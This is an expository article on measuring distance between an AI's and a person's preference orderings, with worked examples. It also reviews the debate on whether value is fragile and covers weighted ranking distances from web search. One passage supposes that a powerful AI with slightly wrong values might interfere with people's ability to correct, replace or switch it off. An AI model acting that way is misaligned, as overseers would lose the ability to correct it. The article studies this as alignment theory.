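# Stakes-weighted and uniform distances between AI preference orderings

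## Counting swapped preferences, weighing them, and measuring regret

A preference ordering is one agent's ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Two agents who rank the same outcomes usually disagree somewhere, and statisticians, economists and voting theorists have devised many ways to measure the disagreement as a single number, called the distance between the orderings. In AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want, one ordering belongs to the person or group whose values set the standard, and the other to an AI system that has learned those values with some mistakes. People use the distance between the two to tell a small mistake from a large one.

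A distance can count the disagreements, weigh each of them by its cost, or ignore most of them and look only at what the AI would end up choosing. The results come apart even in tiny cases. Suppose a person values five outcomes, A, B, C, D and E, at 100, 99, 98, 97 and 0. Four of them are almost equally good and the fifth is a catastrophe. Now take three AI systems, each with a different error in its ordering:

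- Error 1 reverses the top four, which gives D, C, B, A, E.
- Error 2 swaps only D and E, which gives A, B, C, E, D.
- Error 3 moves E to the top, which gives E, A, B, C, D.

### Counting swaps

Here $x \succ y$ means that the person prefers $x$ to $y$, and $x \succ' y$ means that the AI does. We assume that both orderings are transitive, free of ties and complete (they rank every pair). Completeness is a restrictive assumption, because people in everyday situations often lack complete preferences and do not need them (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

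A swap is a pair of outcomes that the two orderings rank in opposite ways. The Kendall distance, which Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, is the number of swaps:

$$K = \#\{(x,y) : x \succ y \ \text{ and } \ y \succ' x\}$$

Every swap adds one to the distance, whichever outcomes it involves. *Using the weighted Kendall Distance to analyze rank data in psychology* (van Doorn, Westfall and Lee, 2021) gives the example of two people who rank four sodas. One ranks them Coke, Pepsi, Fanta, Sprite, and the other ranks them Pepsi, Coke, Sprite, Fanta. They disagree about the order of Coke and Pepsi and the order of Fanta and Sprite, so the distance is 2.

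Moving a single outcome can produce several swaps. In error 3, only E has moved, but it has passed four others, so $K = 4$. Error 1 reverses all six pairs among A, B, C and D, and error 2 reverses one pair.

A list of $n$ outcomes contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, ten in this example, and the distance reaches that maximum when one ordering is the exact reverse of the other. Rescaling by the maximum gives the Kendall coefficient, or Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones:

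$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4K}{n(n-1)}$$

A coefficient of 0 means that half the pairs are swaps. Errors 1, 2 and 3 have coefficients of −0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The ordering of the AI with error 1 therefore correlates negatively with the person's, although the AI could never give up more than 3 points out of 100 when choosing among these outcomes.

Researchers still use the coefficient to evaluate AI systems. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 families rank one another's answers. They compared the results with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote between pairs of model outputs. On one general set of questions, individual models' rankings had average coefficients between 0.09 and 0.29. A Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the individual rankings, reached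 0.36. Six models make 15 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.36 means that almost five pairs are swapped. The coefficient doesn't distinguish a swap between two nearly tied models from a swap between the best and the worst.

### Weighing swaps by utility

To weigh a swap one has to know how much better one outcome is than the other, and an ordering does not contain that information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes ordinal utilities, numbers whose order is all that matters, from interval-valued utilities, where the relative sizes of the differences carry meaning too. The usual way to construct interval-valued utilities goes through lotteries. Offer the person a choice between D for certain and a lottery that yields A with some probability and E otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. If that happens at 97%, and the scale runs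 from 0 for E to 100 for A, then D is worth 97. (This assumes that she values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes.)

The utility gap between two outcomes is the difference between their utilities, $u(x) - u(y)$. The gap-weighted distance adds up the gaps of all the swaps:

$$G = \sum_{x \succ y,\; y \succ' x} \bigl(u(x) - u(y)\bigr)$$

The gap-weighted distance is a special case of a formula that gives every pair of items its own weight, and it uses the utility gap as that weight. Van Doorn and colleagues apply the formula to sodas with weights based on similarity, so swapping Coke and Pepsi counts a tenth as much as swapping Fanta and Sprite. Weights can also depend on an item's position in the list, an approach that web search researchers have developed at length.

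The six gaps for error 1 are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, so $G = 10$. Error 2 has a single gap of 97. Error 3 has gaps of 100, 99, 98 and 97, which sum to 394. A complete reversal would give 404.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, but changing them does not affect a gap-weighted distance expressed as a percentage of its maximum. Moving the zero leaves every gap the same, and changing the unit multiplies every gap by the same factor, so error 1 remains at about 2.5% of the maximum, error 2 at 24% and error 3 at 97.5%. Changing the relative sizes of the gaps can change these percentages. If the person had valued the five outcomes at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, her ordering and all three Kendall distances would be the same, but errors 1 and 3 would tie at 10 out of 20 and error 2 would fall to 1. A gap-weighted distance therefore depends on a measurement of utilities that the Kendall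 distance does not need, and a poor measurement can change how the errors compare.

Interval-valued utilities have no common unit across agents without further assumptions, so one cannot simply average the person's utility gap with the AI's. The gap-weighted distance uses only the person's utilities, which makes it one-sided, unlike the Kendall distance. An AI with error 2 might prefer E to D only slightly, so the swap could be trivial on the AI's own scale.

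### Menus and regret

Neither distance refers to what the AI does. On any given occasion an agent chooses from a menu, the set of outcomes available to it, and takes the one that it ranks highest there. Regret is the value lost, by the person's utilities, when the AI's ordering makes the choice:

$$R(S) = \max_{x \in S} u(x) - u(a_S)$$

Here $S$ is the menu and $a_S$ is the AI's favourite outcome in it. The same subtraction works for choices between things other than outcomes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for instance, defines regret as the utility of the best decision rule minus the utility of the selected one.

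When all five outcomes are available, the AI with error 1 chooses D and loses 3. The AI with error 2 chooses A, as the person would, and loses nothing. The AI with error 3 chooses E and loses 100.

| Error | AI's ordering | Kendall distance (of 10) | Gap-weighted distance (of 404) | Regret, all five available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | D, C, B, A, E | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E, D | 1 | 97 | 0 |
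| 3 | E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 394 | 100 |

From mildest to worst, the errors rank 2, 3, 1 by Kendall distance, 1, 2, 3 by gap-weighted distance, and 2, 1, 3 by regret. Error 1 is worst by Kendall distance because it consists of many swaps, though each involves only a small gap in value. Error 2 has a swap with a gap of 97 but a regret of 0. The AI prefers a catastrophe to a good outcome, but that preference never affects its choice as long as A, B or C is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone choosing among five objects knows that she likes A best and so doesn't need to rank the rest. She can rely on this only while A is available. If A, B and C are all unavailable, the AI with error 2 picks E over D and loses 97 in one choice.

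### How the menu changes the result

Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, measure the distance between two preference orderings by comparing the choices they lead to in every menu of options. For each menu, they count the options that one agent would choose and the other would not, then add up the counts. In their example, two orderings of five options each differ from a third by one swap, so the Kendall distance is 1 in both cases. Swapping the top two options changes the choice in all eight menus that contain both, which gives a distance of 16. Swapping the bottom two changes the choice only in the menu that consists of just that pair, which gives a distance of 2.

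The contrast is sharper when preferences are incomplete. If an agent's ranking of four options is changed by exchanging the second-best with the worst, its choice changes in four menus. An agent with no preferences among the four might choose anything from any menu. Yet the standard extension of pair-counting to incomplete orderings puts both agents equally far from the original.

The basic version of Nishimura and Ok's distance measures how often a swap changes an AI's choice, not how much the AI loses as a result. In the five-outcome example, an AI that swapped only A and B would choose differently in eight menus and lose 1 in each, for a total of 8. The AI with error 2 chooses differently in only one menu but loses 97.

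Combining frequency with severity requires probabilities for the menus. Lu and Boutilier (2010) give a simple model of these in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*. In their example, a hiring committee ranks applicants before it knows who will still want the job. It then uses the ranking as a policy, hiring the highest-ranked applicant who remains available. Each applicant drops out independently with probability $p$, and Lu and Boutilier count how often a committee member's own favourite among those remaining differs from the person hired.

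That count treats every wrong choice as equally bad. Grivet Sébert, Maudet and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Aggregation in the Generalised Unavailable Candidate Model*, replace it with the gap in disutility between the best available candidate and the chosen one, averaged over menus. With utilities attached to outcomes, where they attach disutilities to ranks, this is expected regret:

$$\bar{R} = \sum_{S} P(S)\, R(S)$$

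They also consider a version in which the loss depends on a candidate's rank among those still available. Then choosing E from a menu of D and E would be no worse than choosing B from a menu of A and B, because both are second out of two. They leave open which version is more relevant in voting. For an AI that might choose a catastrophe, only the version with fixed values reflects how bad that choice would be.

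Suppose each of the five outcomes drops out with probability $p$. Error 2 has an effect only when A, B and C are all gone and both D and E remain, which happens with probability $p^3(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.1$, the expected regret is 0.08 for error 2 and 2.78 for error 1. At $p = 0.5$, error 2 is worse, at 3.03 against 1.44 for error 1. The two are equal at about $p = 0.37$. Error 3 is far worse than either at both settings (89.9 and 46.5). The differences between the two settings come only from how often good options are available, since the AI systems and the person's values are the same in both.

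The menu model also shows how the three measures relate. Suppose every menu contains exactly two outcomes and all ten such menus are equally likely. Regret on a menu is the utility gap if the pair is a swap and zero otherwise, so expected regret is the gap-weighted distance divided by ten. If all mistakes are also equally serious, expected regret is proportional to the Kendall distance, as Grivet Sébert and colleagues note. The Kendall distance therefore suits pairwise choices in which all mistakes are equally serious.

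Lu and Boutilier reach a related result. When $p$, the probability that each candidate is unavailable, is 0, only the top of a ranking matters. When $p$ is close enough to 1, any ranking that minimises expected disagreements with a group is also a Kemeny consensus, because almost every menu with more than one candidate has exactly two.

### Near misses

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering uses "near miss" for an AI whose values fall just short of the target, which may have disastrous results. In accident safety, the term means an incident that did no harm but easily could have. The essay's main toy example is an AI with a perfect copy of humanity's utility function except for one flipped sign, so that it minimises what it ought to maximise. This AI is near the target only in the text of its specification, because the flipped sign reverses the entire ordering. On the five outcomes,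 it would produce 10 swaps out of 10, a gap-weighted distance of 404 out of 404, and a regret of 100.

"Near" therefore has meaning only relative to a particular distance, so the most useful definition of a near miss is an error that a given distance places close to the correct ordering. Error 2 is a near miss by Kendall distance but a serious error by gap-weighted distance, and the reverse is true of error 1.

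The ambiguity matters for the fragility of value thesis, which holds that when an agent strongly optimises values that are only slightly wrong, nearly everything of worth is lost. Whether that is true depends in part on how "slightly" is measured. Anyone who wants to call an AI's values almost right also has to establish first which of these measures, if any, would justify the claim.

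## The future without boredom and the fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail. The goal system could be an AI, a civilisation or anything else that steers events.

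Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values and lack one. In one case the missing value is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing again and again. The mind finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and it has done none of these things. There is also a converse case, a mind that values everything except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.)

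In each case he thinks losing that one value makes the future worthless, even though all the others survive. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, but there is more than one value whose loss alone would.

Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom*, written shortly before, that an intelligent agent need not get bored the way people do. Any such agent has a reason to try new things, since otherwise it will miss better options. But an AI that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in this literature of a powerful agent with a worthless goal, would explore only for as long as it expected to find better methods. It would do less research as the returns fell, and eventually it would repeat the best known method indefinitely. People want a steady supply of new things even when the search no longer turns up anything better. Evolution may have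 given them that desire as a means of exploring, but they now want novelty for its own sake.

The same essay also describes aliens who do get bored, but who find an old video game new again if its pixels are a slightly different shade. From a human point of view, most of their civilisation would be doing the same thing over and over. Their values include a slightly wrong form of boredom, and the result looks much as it would if they had no boredom at all.

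These cases show at most that some small errors could be ruinous. They don't show how common such errors are, and Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his earlier posts. The minds in his examples also have complete control over what happens and pursue their values as far as possible.

### Slightly different values under extreme optimisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the thesis a more general form, which applies to any two agents, human or not. If their values still differ slightly after reflection, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be quite low in value by the other's. He separates this from the question of whether agents with slightly different psychologies would arrive at the same values on reflection. Even if they all would, values that did differ could still lead to very different futures.

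The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is a variant of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Two utility functions can agree well over a small set of options, but the agreement may break down over the far larger set that extreme optimisation searches. If it breaks down completely, the option that scores highest on the slightly wrong function has the same expected true value as an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

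He also doubts that the thesis holds without extreme optimisation. Even mild optimisation for paperclips would produce little that people value, but the goal of making paperclips is much more than slightly different from human values. He suggests imagining instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wonky concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard that AI would have to optimise, and in what situations, before it behaved very differently from an AI with the right concepts.

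Whether future AI systems will optimise that hard is an empirical question. A sophisticated agent need not maximise a utility function, and it may have values about its own conduct as well as about outcomes. Some researchers are also trying to design systems that pursue goals only mildly.

### Three meanings of "slightly wrong"

Yudkowsky's cases suggest that values are slightly wrong when only a few of their components are missing. On this reading the thesis is a substantive claim and could be true. But the number of components depends on how one divides values up. Boredom might be one value or several dozen, since people don't mind repeating their breathing but do mind repeating a game whose pixels have changed colour. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also describes someone starting to mutate an exact 1000-byte specification of happiness, and he expects the value it produces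 to fall rapidly. That error is small only in the sense that it changes little of the text, like the flipped sign in the near-miss essay.

"Slightly wrong" could also mean that few pairs are swapped. If an AI ranks a thousand outcomes correctly except that it puts the worst one first, it swaps 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, and the Kendall coefficient is 0.996. If that AI could choose any of the thousand, it would choose the worst. Another AI might swap only the best two outcomes, which is a single pair, and it would lose almost nothing if those two are almost equally good. So the thesis is true of some errors with few swaps and false of others, and anyone who defends it on this reading needs to explain which errors AI systems are likely to have.

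Or it could mean that little value is lost. Then the thesis contradicts itself, because the same choice can't lose both a little and nearly everything. There is a short proof for utility functions. Suppose the AI's utility function $\hat{u}$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the person's utility function $u$, for any outcome. If the AI picks $a$ when the person's favourite was $x$, then $\hat{u}(a) \geq \hat{u}(x)$, and so

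$$u(x) - u(a) \;\leq\; \bigl(\hat{u}(x) + \varepsilon\bigr) - \bigl(\hat{u}(a) - \varepsilon\bigr) \;\leq\; 2\varepsilon$$

The AI loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it optimises and however large the menu.

Anyone who measures closeness by stakes therefore has to replace the thesis that near misses are disastrous with the claim that few orderings are near. On this version, only a small share of the orderings an AI might end up with would preserve most of the value at stake. That leaves open how likely an AI developer is to produce one of them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

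Not every stakes-weighted distance rules out a disastrous near miss. When the AI picks $a$ over $x$, that pair is a swap, so the gap-weighted distance is at least as large as the regret. If the distance is small in absolute terms, the regret must be small too. But a distance that is a small percentage of its maximum can still allow a large regret. Suppose the thousand outcomes have utilities evenly spaced from 0 to 100. Moving the worst to the top gives a regret of 100 but a gap-weighted distance of only 0.3% of the maximum, because the maximum adds up the gaps for all pairs, and most pairs don't affect the AI's choice.

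The contradiction also depends on measuring the loss over the same menus throughout. An AI's values might cause little loss on every menu people have offered it so far, but the loss of nearly all value on a much larger one. This version of the thesis is consistent, and it fits Carlsmith's argument about searching a larger set of options.

### Two goods and a budget of 10

Suppose there are 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, $x$ and $y$. People value both, but the AI values only $x$, so it spends all 10 units on $x$. How much people lose depends on how the two goods combine.

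If the true value is $x \times y$, the best split is 5 and 5, which is worth 25. The AI's split is worth $10 \times 0 = 0$. If the true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, the best split is again 5 and 5, which is worth 4.47. The AI's split is worth 3.16, or about 71% of the best.

| Units of x and y | Value if x × y | Value if √x + √y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 4.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 24 | 4.45 |
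| 7 and 3 | 21 | 4.38 |
| 8 and 2 | 16 | 4.24 |
| 9 and 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

Both columns of values fall from top to bottom, so the two utility functions rank the six splits in the same order. The AI ranks them by $x$ alone, which reverses that order. In both cases, it swaps all 15 pairs and lacks one of the two components, so both counts are the same whether everything is lost or most of the value survives.

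An evaluator could also give the same AI a list of everyday outcomes in which the goods rise together: 1 unit of each, 2 of each, and so on up to 5. Ranking these by $x$ gives the correct order under either utility function, so there are no swaps. If the evaluator took 99% of the test pairs from the everyday list and 1% from the table, 1% of pairs would be swapped. By changing the mixture, the evaluator could get any figure from 0 to 100% without changing the AI.

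Something similar happens with real theories of value. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares three accounts of what makes a life go well: good experiences, satisfied preferences, and a list of goods that includes knowledge and friendship. Today all three recommend roughly the same things, such as money, education and health. A civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might have to choose between them, because they would disagree about whether to create beings in constant bliss who have no knowledge or friends. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, similarly argues that people built moral systems to fit familiar cases, so the systems agree on those cases and disagree on strange ones.

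The losses in the table also depend on how much the AI can change. Suppose the world starts at 5 and 5. If the AI can move only one unit, the product falls by 4% and the sum of square roots by about 0.5%. If it can move three, they fall by 36% and 5%. The product reaches zero only if the AI can move everything. The two sides also need not lose equally. The AI gets half of what it wants from the human optimum, even when people get nothing from the AI's optimum.

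### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an early formal version of the argument. It describes the state of the world, $s$, by $L$ numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility $U$ rises with every attribute. The constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ represents limited resources, and $C$ also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $k$ has a minimum value $b_k$.

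The designer gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, staying within the constraint, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about the sequence of steps it takes.

They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could get a higher score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. They point out that this need not be bad in itself. In the square-root example, $y$ is at its floor of zero, but 71% of the value remains.

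The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states that are at least as good as $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, states that are extreme enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. The minimum value of at least one omitted attribute must also be low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility to $u$, however low $u$ is.

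The proof resembles the earlier one. The set of feasible states at least as good as $u$ is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy score. From there the robot can still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one. A robot that keeps improving its score must therefore leave the set. Conversely, if compactness fails, the guarantee of unlimited loss fails for some incomplete proxy.

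Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

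Their illustration is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising income, how meaningful users' interactions are, the variety of what users see, and the health of the community. True utility is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the proxy covers any two of them, optimising it raises true utility at first but eventually leaves it lower than at the start.

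The loss in the illustration is milder than in the theorem. The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, its maximum is at about 7.07 of each, with the other two at zero, and true utility is then 14.1, or 71% of the best. This matches the figure in the square-root example because an attribute that uses resources equal to its square grows as the square root of the resources put into it. Users end up worse off than before because the system starts out with plenty of variety and a healthy community. They would lose nearly everything only if an omitted attribute could become extremely bad, which is plausible for freedom from pain but less obviously so for variety in a news feed.

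*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) includes a later result in which the proxy omits nothing. An agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a final goal, where it receives a reward of $M$. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of $M/20$ for being in the intermediate state, which is useful only as a means. After each visit to the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time elsewhere, so its average reward from pursuing the goal is low. Staying in the intermediate state gives a higher average reward under the proxy, so the agent never moves on.

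This is compatible with the $2\varepsilon$ bound, because the error is small only relative to $M$. An error of $M/20$ is 5% of the final reward, but it is more than the agent can earn on average by doing what its designers wanted, so the proxy is badly wrong relative to what is attainable.

### Whether values multiply

In the two-goods example, the loss is total if the values of the goods are multiplied and moderate if they are added. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the value of the future is better represented as a product of many factors. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. Such a world might still lack most of the value it could have had. Its population may be far too small, if more flourishing lives are better. Its people may also have the wrong view of wellbeing, or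 ban some of the most valuable goods.

If 20 factors are each at 90% of their best, multiplying them gives 12% of the maximum value, while averaging them gives 90%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have about $10^{-20}$ of the value of a near-best one. Multiplying 200 factors at about 79% each is enough to produce that figure. The figure assumes that values multiply, so it can't count as evidence that they do.

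Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value allows a more direct test. They measure value through lotteries, the usual way to construct interval-valued utilities, and set extinction at zero. Anyone who thinks the common-sense utopia has lost most of its potential value must therefore prefer a coin toss between the best achievable future and extinction over a guarantee of that utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious on this definition, though they end up accepting it. People who would refuse the coin toss have values that are less fragile in this respect.

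### Learned values and later correction

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, questioned the thesis that value is fragile in a 2019 post. She noted that the usual illustrations involve somebody who tries to write down what is valuable and leaves something out entirely. She argued that machine learning doesn't produce errors of that kind. A person describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from many faces will have an imperfect impression that still looks very much like a face. She guessed that learned values would be somewhat off but much less destructive than written ones. Carlsmith agrees that Yudkowsky's examples show only rather specific kinds of slight differences in values.

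The two-goods example gives her reply some support. Suppose the true value is $x \times y$, and the AI has learned to value both goods and multiply them, but with the wrong weights, so it maximises $x^{0.6}y^{0.4}$. It chooses 6 and 4 and keeps 96% of the value. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it chooses 9 and 1 and still keeps 36%. An AI that omits $y$ keeps nothing.

But suppose the AI has learned to add the goods and maximises $0.51x + 0.49y$. Its objective includes both goods with almost equal weights, yet it spends everything on $x$ and the value falls to zero. This AI makes no mistakes on the everyday list, so training on such cases would not reveal the error. Grace's reply therefore depends on whether the training data include enough cases where one good has nearly disappeared.

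Grace's comparison with faces is weaker for a related reason. A face generator is meant to produce typical faces, but a powerful optimiser would look for whatever scores highest. Images optimised to excite a neural network as strongly as possible often look like noise. Grace's argument therefore requires a learned standard that stays accurate on the options an optimiser would select, not only on ordinary examples.

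Grace returned to the question in the Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, which also covers whether deep learning systems are already fairly good at understanding what people intend. In a later note on another of his essays, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever argued a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. His point was about how much one has to get it to want. Evidence that an AI can describe human values accurately therefore doesn't settle whether it has them. If training produced an AI that understood those values but pursued something quite different, its values would be more than slightly wrong, and the fragility thesis would not be needed to explain the danger.

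Grace gave more weight to another objection. An AI's errors become permanent if it suddenly takes over the world. If it only becomes a large part of the world's systems, people can keep modifying and replacing it. The outcome then depends on how fast they can correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. The world already contains many agents and institutions whose aims conflict with broader human values, and law and social pressure restrain them to some extent. This objection rejects the assumption that one fixed set of values will control everything, but it doesn't dispute the fragility thesis itself.

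Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar within their model. They let the designer replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot might do any amount of damage for a tiny gain, the designer gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately. If the robot wastes no resources, the designer can do better by giving it a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, so that any small gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Repeating this produces steady improvement for as long as some attributes remain more sensitive than others. It works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to replace the proxy. Grace's objection relies on roughly the same conditions, and a powerful AI with slightly wrong values might have reasons to violate both.

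Differences between people are another argument against the thesis. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that people in general share Yudkowsky's idea of boredom, since many are content to keep succeeding in the same way year after year. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent in experience machines. If slight differences in values were enough to ruin the future, then given enough power, these people would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that made paperclips. One could answer that people would converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still expects that many people, given complete control of the future, would create one far better than a future of paperclips. If he is right, the thesis fails in its most general form, because some slight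 differences in values leave a future with a good deal of value even under extreme optimisation.

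## Weighted ranking distances from web search

Search engineers often compare one engine's results with another's, or the order in which an engine lists pages with the order in which people click on them. The Kendall distance is a standard tool for this, but it treats all swaps equally, which can give misleading answers.

In *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, Vigna (2014) scored the importance of about four million English Wikipedia pages in several ways. One score counts the links to a page, and another, PageRank, also considers the importance of the linking pages. Their top twenties are much alike, with the United States first in both, yet the Kendall coefficient between the two rankings is only 0.75. He also compared two scores based on how few links separate a page from the rest. Harmonic centrality puts the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II at the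 top. Closeness ranks nearly isolated pages too high, and its top twenty includes an obscure rural district, a remix album and a long series of lists of members of parliament. Yet the coefficient between these two rankings is 0.92, the highest of any pair.

Both results arise because obscure pages vastly outnumber famous ones. Among pages with only one or two incoming links, the coefficient between link counts and PageRank is 0.31, and this noise lowers the overall coefficient. Closeness and harmonic centrality agree almost exactly on 89% of pages, so the other 11% have little effect on their coefficient, even though they include the pages that closeness wrongly ranks at the top.

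By Kendall distance, then, closeness is a near miss. Vigna gave a page at rank $r$ the weight $1/r$ and weighted each pair by the sum of its two weights. The coefficient for link counts and PageRank rose to 0.95, and the one for closeness and harmonic centrality fell to 0.28. (One result still looked suspicious to him, a coefficient of 0.65 between closeness and PageRank.)

### Weights for items, positions and pairs

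Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), working at Yahoo, built a more general distance in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*. They wanted it to reflect how relevant each page is, where in the list an error occurs, and whether two swapped pages are near duplicates. They also wanted it to reduce to the Kendall distance when all weights are equal.

Their first version gives each item $i$ a weight $w_i$ and multiplies the weights of the two items in each swap:

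$$K_w = \sum_{\text{swaps } \{i,j\}} w_i w_j$$

In their example, items a, b and c have weights 1, 2 and 3. One ranking is a, b, c and the other is b, c, a. Item a drops below both of the others, so the weighted distance is $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 5$, while the Kendall distance is 2. The weights work like duplicates. If b stood for two identical items and c for three, a would drop below five items, and an ordinary count of swaps would also give 5.

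The second version makes errors near the top cost more. Let $\delta_i$ be the cost of exchanging the items in positions $i-1$ and $i$, and let $p_i$ be a running total of these costs, starting from $p_1 = 1$. An item that moves from position $i$ to position $\sigma(i)$ has an average cost per step of

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{p_i - p_{\sigma(i)}}{i - \sigma(i)}$$

with $\bar{p}_i = 1$ if it stays where it is. The distance multiplies these averages for each swap:

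$$K_\delta = \sum_{\text{swaps } \{i,j\}} \bar{p}_i \, \bar{p}_j$$

For the same two rankings, a cost of 1 for the top exchange and 0.5 for the one below it gives running totals of 1, 2 and 2.5. The average costs are 0.75 for a, 1 for b and 0.5 for c, so the distance is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 1.125$.

The third version gives each pair its own dissimilarity $D_{ij}$:

$$K_D = \sum_{\text{swaps } \{i,j\}} D_{ij}$$

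Swapping two copies of the same news story then costs almost nothing, even if both are highly relevant and appear at the top. The combined formula multiplies everything together:

$$K^* = \sum_{\text{swaps } \{i,j\}} w_i w_j \, \bar{p}_i \, \bar{p}_j \, D_{ij}$$

In Yahoo's data, the average click-through rate was 48.8% for the first result, 14.6% for the second, 8.9% for the third, and 2.7% for both the ninth and the tenth. Kumar and Vassilvitskii weighted each exchange of adjacent results by the difference between their positions' click-through rates. Exchanging the first and second results therefore counts six times as much as exchanging the second and third, and exchanging the ninth and tenth adds nothing to the distance. For another dataset, of about 140,000 queries, they took item weights from human judges' grades of the top five results, on a scale from 0 to 3.

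Kumar and Vassilvitskii had no independent measure of how far apart two rankings are, so they tested whether the Kendall distance agreed with Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each item has moved. They proved that the generalised versions of the two distances always stay within a factor of three of each other. On the Yahoo data, the two also correlated better with weights than without them. The shortfall from perfect correlation fell from 0.040 to between 0.022 and 0.026 on the click data, and from 0.058 to 0.040 on the graded results. This suggests that the choice between the two formulas matters less once there are weights, but it isn't evidence that the weights are correct, since two formulas with the same wrong weights could agree just as well.

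### Which metric properties survive

A distance should obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one ranking to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Otherwise, two rankings could both be close to a third and still be very far from each other.

The version with pairwise dissimilarities satisfies the triangle inequality. If two rankings order a pair differently, any third ranking must order that pair differently from one of them. Every $D_{ij}$ in the direct distance therefore appears at least once in the sum of the two distances through the third ranking. The proof does not require the dissimilarities to satisfy a triangle inequality, so the $D_{ij}$ can be any non-negative numbers. The distance is also symmetric. If some $D_{ij}$ are zero, it is a pseudometric, which has the other properties of a metric but allows two different rankings to be at distance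 zero. Fixed item weights are a special case, with $D_{ij} = w_i w_j$.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii also claim that the triangle inequality holds for position weights, but their own costs of 1 and 0.5 give a counterexample. The direct distance from a, b, c to c, b, a is 2.0625, while the route through a, c, b and then c, a, b has steps of 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. Their proof treats the average costs $\bar{p}_i$ as item weights, which are fixed, but the average costs change with the pair of rankings being compared. The combined formula has the same problem whenever it includes unequal position weights.

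Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation*, found a way to weight positions without losing the triangle inequality. They started from a result by John Kemeny, who listed conditions that a distance between rankings should satisfy and proved that only the Kendall distance satisfies them. One condition depends on when a ranking lies between two others, which means that, for every pair of items, it agrees with at least one of them. Kemeny required that the distance between two rankings equal the sum of their distances to a third exactly when the third lies between them.

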